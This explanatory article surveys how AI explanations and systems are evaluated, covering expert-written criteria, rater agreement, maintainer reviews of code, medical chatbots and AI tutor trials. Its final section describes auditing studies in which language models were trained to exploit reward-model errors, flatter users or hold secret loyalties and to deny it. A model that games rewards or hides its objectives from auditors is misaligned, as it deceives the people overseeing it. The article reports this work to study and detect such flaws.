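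Wadie and colleagues also sorted the studies by what they measured. Three reported only the AI's accuracy, 13 reported effects on the process of care, such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did in response. None measured patients' health. Few studies in either review both tested explanations and involved patients, so the research the two reviews describe barely overlaps.

### A trial that followed patients

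Wadie and colleagues left out conventional mammography, where researchers have measured outcomes for patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read. This cut their reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

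The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the interval rules out an increase that large. The interval includes 1, so the result does not show that AI lowered the rate.

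Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures follow from the interval cancers and the number found at screening, which the European panel gives as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without:

With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%, slightly above the reported figure because of rounding

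Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 and missed 0.2 fewer, so most of the difference comes from the extra cancers found. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, so standard screening would probably have found many of the extra ones later, or they would never have caused harm. The panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

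Gommers and colleagues provide much better evidence about a whole system than any of the reader studies, but their trial did not test explanations. Radiologists in the AI group got the sorting and the support together, and no group used the same system with explanations added or removed. A trial that did this and measured interval cancers would probably need more than 590,000 women in each arm. Researchers would need about that many for an 80% chance of confirming the difference between the two rates in the Swedish trial, assuming those are the true rates, and an explanation would probably change the rate by less than the whole system did. To compare explanations, they would have to use a measure further removed from patients' outcomes, such as the cancers radiologists find or the mistakes they make on stored images.

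## How do practitioners combine expert feedback with task-level metrics?

In their survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the most common way to check explanations is to compare them with expert knowledge. Experts can also help at other stages of an evaluation, and how their input affects the task score depends on the stage.

| What experts do | What they start from | What they produce | How it joins the task score |
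|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the task and the cost of errors | Their own work | A set of cases and a price for each kind of mistake | It defines the score |
| Write criteria | A blank page or a draft list | A checklist, sometimes with points | A person or program applies it to every output |
| Grade outputs | Finished outputs | Ratings, preferences, or decisions to accept or reject | It serves as the score or appears beside it |
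| Explain results in interviews | A prototype or a finished test | Reasons, misreadings and requests | It helps to explain the score and guides the next design |

Experts give judgments in all four roles, but to learn how well they work with a system, researchers have to give them the task and count their mistakes.

### Choosing the task and the cost of errors

The fraud analysts helped set the values used to calculate percent dollar regret, and estimates like theirs can determine who appears to do better. Under those values, approving one fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, while declining three legitimate $100 purchases costs $240. If the experts had set the cost of an approved fraud at twice the purchase value instead of three times, it would have cost $200, less than the three declined purchases.

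OpenAI used experts on a much larger scale for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of professional tasks. According to Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of studies, people with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations.

Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, also let experts define success. For its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, built tasks from their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what would make a change acceptable, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Because the metric already includes these experts' judgment, a good rating from them would not independently confirm a good score.

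### Writing criteria

Experts can settle written criteria once, and a program can then use them to score any number of outputs. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to explanations written by language models. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) settled the criteria for seven tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours.

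To save the experts' time, OpenAI's o3 model first searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. The experts removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until it covered what they considered important. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are more likely to get worse quickly.

Another language model then applies the list. It splits an explanation into separate claims, merges repeated ones, and gives 0 to any claim that the patient's data don't support. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and marks each group 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. A claim that belongs to several groups keeps its best mark, and the score is the average over all *n* claims:

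score = (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>) / n

Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk contains four claims. Two fully match a criterion and score 1 each, one is too vague and scores 0.5, and one mentions visible distress that nobody recorded and scores 0. The explanation's score is the average, 2.5/4, or 0.625.

The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may show agreement, since o3 drew on literature that the experts also know, and a competent draft should need few corrections. It may also show anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. A busy surgeon who reads a list of plausible criteria may cross out the obvious errors but not notice that a criterion is missing. Because every expert worked from a draft, the 90% figure can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by asking some experts to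 write their own list first, or by planting a few wrong criteria in the draft and counting how many the experts remove.

The later checks are also inconclusive. Experts reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and mostly agreed with the scores, but Havaldar and colleagues had already revised the scoring model's instructions until the experts were satisfied. The six people who checked the model's individual steps on 35 examples were doctoral students in machine learning.

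Havaldar and colleagues also compared the scores with six language models' accuracy on the tasks and found no consistent relation. A model's explanation can include everything a clinician would look for even when its sepsis prediction is wrong. A high score isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful either, because the criteria describe how experts reason, and the model may have reached its answer another way. No clinician used these explanations to make a decision, so the score doesn't measure whether they would help.

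HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, uses a separate checklist for every conversation, whereas the T-FIX criteria apply to any explanation for the same task. TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. A response gains up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains.

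The choice of criteria strongly affects the results. In a chart from OpenAI, seven models score between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full benchmark, but between 82.6% and 92.8% on a subset that uses only criteria validated by at least two doctors. The same models score between 0% and 31.6% on a subset of difficult conversations.

Longer responses also tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. LLMReference, which tracks results on its *HealthBench* page, therefore prefers scores adjusted for length. The highest on the page, from June 2026, is 57.0 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or 55.6 before the adjustment. The unadjusted score is lower than the 59.8% in OpenAI's chart for the much older o3. This is only weak evidence that o3 gives better advice, because the two models' answers may have differed greatly in length.

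HealthBench also shows how far experts' performance can differ from experts' standards. Doctors wrote the criteria, but other doctors didn't meet many of them. In OpenAI's first tests, responses that doctors wrote without help scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors rarely answer patients in long typed messages, so a low score is poor evidence about how they treat patients in a clinic.

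### Grading outputs and measuring agreement

Before a team relies on an expert's grades, it should find out whether another expert would give the same ones. The percentage of matching grades is a poor guide when experts accept most outputs, because they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two of the bank's analysts each review 100 explanations and accept 80.

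| | Second analyst accepts | Second analyst rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First analyst rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 explanations. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would both have accepted 64 and both rejected 4, for a chance agreement of 68%:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The low kappa reflects a real problem. Each analyst rejected 20 explanations, but only 10 of these were the same, so the bank can't rely on either analyst to find the bad ones. If each had accepted half of the explanations and they had still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6.

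Kappa can also make good agreement look mediocre. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts review 150 templates, short programs that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering voted on that branch's 30 templates. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.589, but another agreement measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.914 for the same votes.

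When raters accept nearly everything, kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance, while AC1 attributes little of it to chance. In the bank's example, kappa puts chance agreement at 68% and AC1 puts it at 32%, which gives a kappa of 0.375 and an AC1 of 0.71. The two EngTrace figures together imply that the experts approved about 90% of the templates and that any two of them agreed about 93% of the time. Agreement on the same votes can look moderate or excellent depending on the measure, so a team that reports only one should also publish the counts.

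Experts can agree and still be wrong, so Gull and colleagues planted four defective templates in each branch without telling the experts which they were. The experts rejected them 60 times out of 60. They also solved a problem from each template by hand before seeing its solution, and 459 of the 504 answers that could be compared were within 1% of that solution. Few studies collect both judgements, like these votes, and task performance, like these hand solutions, from the same people.

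The experts also found faults that three language models had missed. In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates the models had passed. Gull and colleagues then revised the templates over six rounds, stopping only when the experts unanimously approved all 150, so the final unanimity does not measure independent agreement.

### When experts rate explanations on a scale

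Experts agreed far less in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), which developed explanations for automatic controllers that act on forecasts. Such a controller may heat a greenhouse at dawn because the air is forecast to become too cold by mid-morning. In the paper's example, LIME attributes the decision to the current low temperatures. The new method's explanation also includes the forecast and the temperature the greenhouse would have reached without heating.

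Seven experts gave 155 ratings of the new explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely they agreed. It is similar to kappa but also works for rating scales.

| Quality | Average rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness | 3.08 | Not reported |

The experts barely agreed in their ratings of accuracy (alpha = 0.12). The choice of experts may be one reason. Four were control engineers, one was a mathematician and two were psychologists. A psychologist can judge whether an explanation is clear but has no obvious basis for rating its technical accuracy or its usefulness to a chemical plant operator.

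The experts were more consistent when they compared explanations side by side. They chose the new method over LIME in 68% of comparisons when asked which explanation better identified the root cause, and in 62% when asked which would better support their decisions in a control room. The second question comes close to a task-level metric, but the answers are predictions, since nobody used either explanation to run a control room. Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies of operators' decisions to future work.

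Their main automatic score doesn't fill the gap, because it compares an explanation's text with a human-written reference. The new method scored 0.478 on the greenhouse data and LIME scored 0.311, but operators could still make the same mistakes with both. Similarly, the fraud analysts felt surer with explanations but lost no less money.

### Checking automatic graders against experts

Expert grading is expensive, so developers train or instruct language models to imitate it. For GDPval, professionals compare an AI model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. *Empirical Economics of AI* reports that OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with these professionals 66% of the time, while they agree with one another 71% of the time.

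The 5-percentage-point gap understates the difference between the grader and the experts because some agreement comes from luck. If every comparison had two possible answers, and both the experts and the grader chose each one half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. The experts' agreement would then be 21 points above chance and the grader's 16 points, about a quarter less. The corresponding kappas would be 0.42 and 0.32.

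The average also hides differences between models. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that the grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, matches experts less well on work by OpenAI's own capable models. Agreement is highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a person's. The grader is therefore less dependable for comparing leading models, which interests developers most. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader "a full substitute for industry expert graders", according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

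Even experts' preferences can be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on slide presentations. The model may have been better at the work that needed slides. Graders may also have rewarded attractive formatting, and a win rate can't separate the two effects.

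HealthBench's grader matched doctors about as well as doctors matched one another, according to The Decoder. That supports using the grader for the same kind of criteria, but a grader that does well on one kind of judgement can fail on another. In EngTrace, the automatic check of final answers gave the same verdict as experts on 93% of 300 responses. The experts also marked faulty steps in solutions whose final answers were correct, and the two automatic checks for such steps found only 36% of them. A company that relied on the 93% figure to justify automatic grading of whole solutions would miss most of these faults.

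### What interviews add

Interviews can show why an explanation fails, which scores rarely do. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about a planned system that warns doctors when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Each participant saw the same patient case with a SHAP chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an Anchors rule, and answered questions about understanding, usefulness and trust. The interviews lasted 27 to 43 minutes. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first.

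Their comments were more informative than the ranking. Six people at first mistook the three counterfactuals for measurements of one patient over time, but each row was a separate "what if". Clinicians also warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to order an unnecessary transfusion. Others wanted the SHAP chart to show normal ranges or the change in a value since the last test. Eight suggested combining methods, such as showing SHAP first and offering counterfactuals for doubtful cases.

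The interviews also show that a favourable opinion does not guarantee correct understanding. Twelve of the 15 participants said the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, but six had misread the table, so at least three must have done both. They may have understood it by the end, after an interviewer had explained it, but a doctor who misread the table at work would have no interviewer to correct the mistake.

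The experts may have preferred SHAP partly because it was shown as a bar chart, while the counterfactuals came as a table of numbers and the rule as text. Everyone also saw only one patient. Haas and colleagues had planned an application-grounded evaluation, but they call the study a prototype-based evaluation with experts because nobody performed a real task.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes its interviews with three specialists as closest to application-grounded evaluation. The specialists explored a display that compares several explanations of a weather-data model. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The researchers didn't test whether the specialists rejected wrong predictions, a test that would have shown whether their confidence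 in the display was justified.

### Would a professional accept the work?

Sometimes an expert's decision is part of the task. An open-source project uses a change to its code only if a maintainer merges it, so the maintainer's verdict is closer to the real outcome than a quality rating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared maintainers' verdicts with the results of automatic tests.

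In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project's own tests on 38% of its tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one. Such an estimate expresses expert opinion as working time, which a company can compare with the time the model saved.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers as reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a model's change solves each one. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who had written them, and said whether they would merge each one. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected.

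The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model at the human level would score 100%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems, and maintainers would merge its changes for 24% of them:

adjusted merge rate = 24 / 68 = 35%

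The adjustment reduces the gap between tests and maintainers from 36 points to 25. Across the five models, METR found that it reduces the average gap from 35 points to 24. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but didn't meet the project's standards of style and quality.

The human baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted gap in the example could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. Unlike in normal work, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, and later models may have a different gap.

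Cognition built FrontierCode to score code changes automatically, using both tests and maintainers' criteria. Cognition reports that it accepts bad changes 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Maintainers supply their criteria before the test, whereas METR asked them to judge every change. FrontierCode therefore takes less work to repeat on new models, but it can miss a fault that no maintainer foresaw.

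Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the main score in version 1.1 of FrontierCode gives partial credit, and that Cognition separately reports a pass rate, for which each change either passes or fails. A main score of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would merge half of a model's changes.

### Rules for combining ratings and metrics

The bank can most safely combine expert feedback with task-level metrics by choosing one metric before the study begins, such as the money analysts lose, and using experts' ratings to explain the result. If it instead tested the metric and four ratings and reported whichever improved, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false success, assuming five independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05.

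If losses don't fall, the ratings can still help the bank find out why. If analysts call the explanations confusing, the bank can redesign the display. If analysts find the explanations clear but already know what they contain, a clearer display won't help.

The bank could add a veto for serious errors, because a weighted score lets good qualities make up for a dangerous fault. Suppose a doctor's checklist for a conversation about chest pain awards 10 points for advice to call an ambulance and 5 points each for four other qualities. A response that omits that advice but has the other four qualities earns 20 of 30 points, or 67%. FrontierCode 1.1 avoids this problem by giving zero to any change that fails an essential criterion.

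The bank has to define a serious error in advance and decide where the veto applies. If one serious error anywhere in the study rules out a display, a larger study is more likely to reject it. If serious errors occur in 1% of payments, a test of 100 payments has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a test of 500 has a 99% chance. The bank could instead set a maximum error rate, or score each payment with a serious error as zero and average the scores across all payments, much as FrontierCode does with its tasks.

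A weighted score is convenient when the bank needs a single number, but the choice of weights can determine which display scores higher. Suppose analysts prevent 80% of avoidable losses with display A and 70% with display B, but rate A 3.4 out of 5 and B 4.4. Before combining the two measures, the bank has to convert the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. It can treat the lowest rating, 1, as 0, which gives A 60 and B 85, or take each rating as a percentage of 5, which gives 68 and 88.

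| Weight of task and rating | How the bank converts ratings | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Lowest rating counts as 0 | 76.0 | 73.0 | A |
| 70% and 30% | Lowest rating counts as 0 | 74.0 | 74.5 | B |
| 70% and 30% | Rating divided by 5 | 76.4 | 75.4 | A |
| 50% and 50% | Lowest rating counts as 0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | B |

The analysts' performance and ratings are the same in every row. The two middle rows also use the same weights, so only the conversion changes the winner. If the lowest rating counts as 0, A wins whenever the task score has more than 71% of the weight. The bank should therefore set the weights and the conversion before it sees any results, and report both original scores along with the weight at which the ranking changes.

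## How does the distinction apply to language models and agents?

The three kinds of evaluation carry over easily to explanations that language models write. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes on the way to an answer, into short, self-contained steps that a reader can check and correct one at a time. An automatic, functionally-grounded test on mathematics problems showed no loss of accuracy. In a human-grounded user study, participants rated the new format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary traces. Neither result establishes that readers catch more of the model's mistakes.

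Whole systems fit less neatly. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how well people understand a model, but someone who evaluates a chatbot usually wants to know whether it helps. Suppose the bank builds a chatbot for customers whose payments it has blocked. It could test the chatbot in four ways:

| Test | Who takes part | What they do | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 1,000 stored questions with known answers | Nobody | Nothing | Functionally-grounded |
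| Preference vote | Lay people | Choose the better of two replies | Human-grounded |
| Scripted chat | Lay people | Pretend that the bank has blocked their payment | Human-grounded |
| Field trial with half of the affected customers, chosen at random | Intended users | Sort out their own blocked payment | Application-grounded |

The vote is a binary forced choice, which has the same weakness here as it does for explanations. People may prefer a warm, confident reply even if it leaves the payment blocked. HealthBench and GDPval, like the bank's benchmark, involve no users. No patient acts on the advice a model gives in HealthBench, and nobody uses the work it produces for GDPval.

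### Agents that work alone

An agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, often with no person involved until the end. The bank might use one to match each night's incoming payments to invoices. It could test the agent on last month's payments and compare the matches with those the accountants confirmed. This test has no participants, so it is functionally-grounded under the 2017 definitions, the kind furthest from real use. Yet the agent gets the same inputs as it would at work, produces the same output, and is judged by the same standard.

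The bank's overnight faithfulness script is also automatic, but it scores a property of attributions that may or may not help an analyst. The agent's test doesn't have to assume that its score reflects what helps an analyst, because no analyst has to act on the output. For agents, then, we can tell little about the quality of the evidence from the absence of people in the test. It is more useful to ask what still has to go right after the agent passes.

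An automated test misses very little that matters about a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can check, as long as the formal statement is the intended one. It misses a good deal about a code change, because maintainers have to read the code and build on it, and METR's reviewers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. The bank's test could miss a new type of invoice, or an agent that matches every payment correctly but overwrites customer records. It also doesn't measure whether the accountants get more done, which would require a trial with them.

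### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A benchmark can be badly wrong about the outcome when a person has to act on the model's output. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

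| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, participants often left out symptoms, so the model had less information than when it read the whole scenario. GPT-4o still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. Roughly half of the drop from the model's performance on the whole scenario therefore came before the model replied, and the rest came after.

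Bean and colleagues also checked two cheaper substitutes for testing with people. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using them. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict where people failed. A simulated patient describes its symptoms in an orderly way and processes the whole reply, which a person may not do.

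The participants were members of the general public, the chatbots' intended users, but they were healthy and acting out someone else's illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or less coherently. The three models are also old, and newer ones may produce better follow-up questions. These limits affect the size of the gap more than its cause, because a model can't take into account symptoms that the user leaves out.

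### Three trials of AI tutors

Three application-grounded trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors on students' own coursework, with mixed results. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Randomly assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grade-level groups | 30 instructors |
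| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| How students reached the tutor | In lessons that teachers planned around it | One click away during daily practice | Through the course website |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median student messaged it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% ever used it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year on a mathematics test | −0.29 to −0.37 SD in final grades |

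Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial. In half the classrooms, teachers built two lessons a week around Guided Learning, a mode in which Google's Gemini asks students questions to lead them towards an answer. Students worked in pairs on a shared device and then discussed the material as a class. Teachers in the other classrooms had the same training but taught as usual. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Guided Learning.

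The gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who started stronger gained more. If that relation is linear, students who started 1 SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started 1 SD below gained only 0.06 SD. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the classrooms also got devices, pair work and a new lesson structure. Google and Fab AI write that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's.

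*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in Tennessee who already attended daily remedial sessions. Pupils in randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available beside each problem. The other grades kept their usual sessions, some of which used other practice software without an AI tutor.

No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't show whether the tutor caused the gain. A study of explanations has the same flaw if it lacks a prediction-only arm. Oreopoulos and Low compared their result with earlier estimates for Khan Academy alone and found a similar gain per hour of practice. The pupils' messages from the second year may explain why. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were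 one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a different figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That is a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect on pupils who stay in it, since the lower figures include pupils who left remedial sessions as they improved. But it combines the effects of the practice and the tutor, so it is no better evidence of the tutor's own effect.

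The University of Maryland wanted evidence before it offered its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. In courses taught by instructors from both groups, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD, significant only at the 0.10 level. Students with access also participated much less (0.90 SD less) in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions.

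Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused these losses, because so few students used it. About 15% of those with access opened it at all, and about 40% of these had a single session. If it lowered grades only through the students who used it, each of them must have lost roughly:

0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD

That would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which isn't believable for a tool that many students opened once. The instructors may have taught differently once they had the assistant. With only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance in how strictly they graded or how many online activities they set.

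Only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer. The rest left it on the default setting, which answers directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students. It does provide good evidence that most students ignore an optional assistant.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that learning improved among 7,200 students when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Course activity and student satisfaction did not change, so a university that measured only those would have concluded that the tools had no effect. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial with British school pupils, those who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. But 33% of the control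 group and 28% of the tutor group did not take the final test, so the comparison is biased if weaker pupils dropped out of one group more than the other.

### What a benchmark of tutoring could have foretold

A typical tutoring benchmark gives a model a scripted conversation with a student and grades the reply. Such a test could have predicted some of what happened. It would probably have shown that Guided Learning tends to ask questions rather than give solutions, as it did in the Sierra Leone classrooms, asking guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and giving solutions outright in 2.1%. It would also have shown that Maryland's assistant gives answers away on its default setting.

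That difference matters for learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier trial in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. A version that only guided them avoided the harm. Researchers who measured only the work students did with the AI would have missed this harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. Help from an AI tutor made students more likely to get their next attempt right, but there was much weaker evidence that they remembered more on a later test.

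A benchmark couldn't have predicted how often students would ask for help, because every item starts with a student who has already asked. In Tennessee, most students seldom messaged Khanmigo even after a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave elementary-school students dedicated time with an AI reading tutor, and nearly half of those working alone never used it.

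A benchmark also doesn't show what the tutor will replace, and the same tutor could produce a large gain in one place and none in another. In Sierra Leone the tutor replaced ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while in Tennessee it replaced small-group sessions that often had their own practice software.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared experts' ratings of AI tutors with what students learned from them. They recruited 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to take practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. Between two tests, participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that the AI models had written.

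AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, and human tutoring raised them by about 0.6 points more than AI tutoring. The experts clearly preferred some models' materials, including those from Anthropic's Opus models. Yet some models with poor ratings taught about as well as the human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of response speed, which an expert can't judge from a lesson plan. The median reply took 1.9 seconds from the fastest model and 31 seconds from the slowest. In mathematics sessions, students with faster tutors sent more messages, got more practice problems right and improved more.

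The claim that low-rated models matched human tutors is weaker than it sounds. Northcutt and colleagues counted a model as equivalent if its gain was reliably within 4.1 points of the human tutors' gain. Human tutoring beat the videos by only about 6.7 points, so a model could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. Each model also taught only about 160 sessions, too few to rank the models precisely by how much people learned from them. The pooled result for all AI tutors is stronger because it rules out a shortfall of more than about 2.2 points. But no group practised alone, so the gain may have come largely from doing problems for an hour.

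### Audits of models with planted flaws

In interpretability research on language models, the intended user is often another researcher who wants to find or fix a flaw in a model. An application-grounded test of an interpretability tool would therefore measure whether auditors find more flaws with the tool than without it. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so if an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers work around this by planting a flaw themselves.

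Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit invented errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these errors was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

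The three teams that found it had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the data, trying prompts that might reveal it and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it. This suggests that access helps, but if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this team. The teams also chose their own methods, so their success can't show which methods were responsible.

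*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test repeatable. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers compared the tool sets by how often the agent succeeded.

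The agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools did well when tested on their own but didn't make the agent more successful. Functionally-grounded scores can similarly fail to show how much a tool helps a person with a task, though here the user was a program. If companies leave audits to agents, the agent is the intended user, so a test without people is again close to the real task.

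### Does a planted flaw make the task real?

Marks and colleagues had real auditors use real tools on a manufactured target, much as Sarti and colleagues did with translators. Such an audit can count as application-grounded under the 2017 definition, which allows experts to do part of their task.

A test in which every model has a flaw is easier than a real audit in one important way, because the auditors know there is something to find. Suppose an auditing method catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 50 models in 1,000 have a hidden flaw, the method flags 40 of them and 95 sound models, so only about 30% of the models it flags are flawed. Researchers can't measure false alarms when every model has a flaw, but they could if they included models they hadn't altered.

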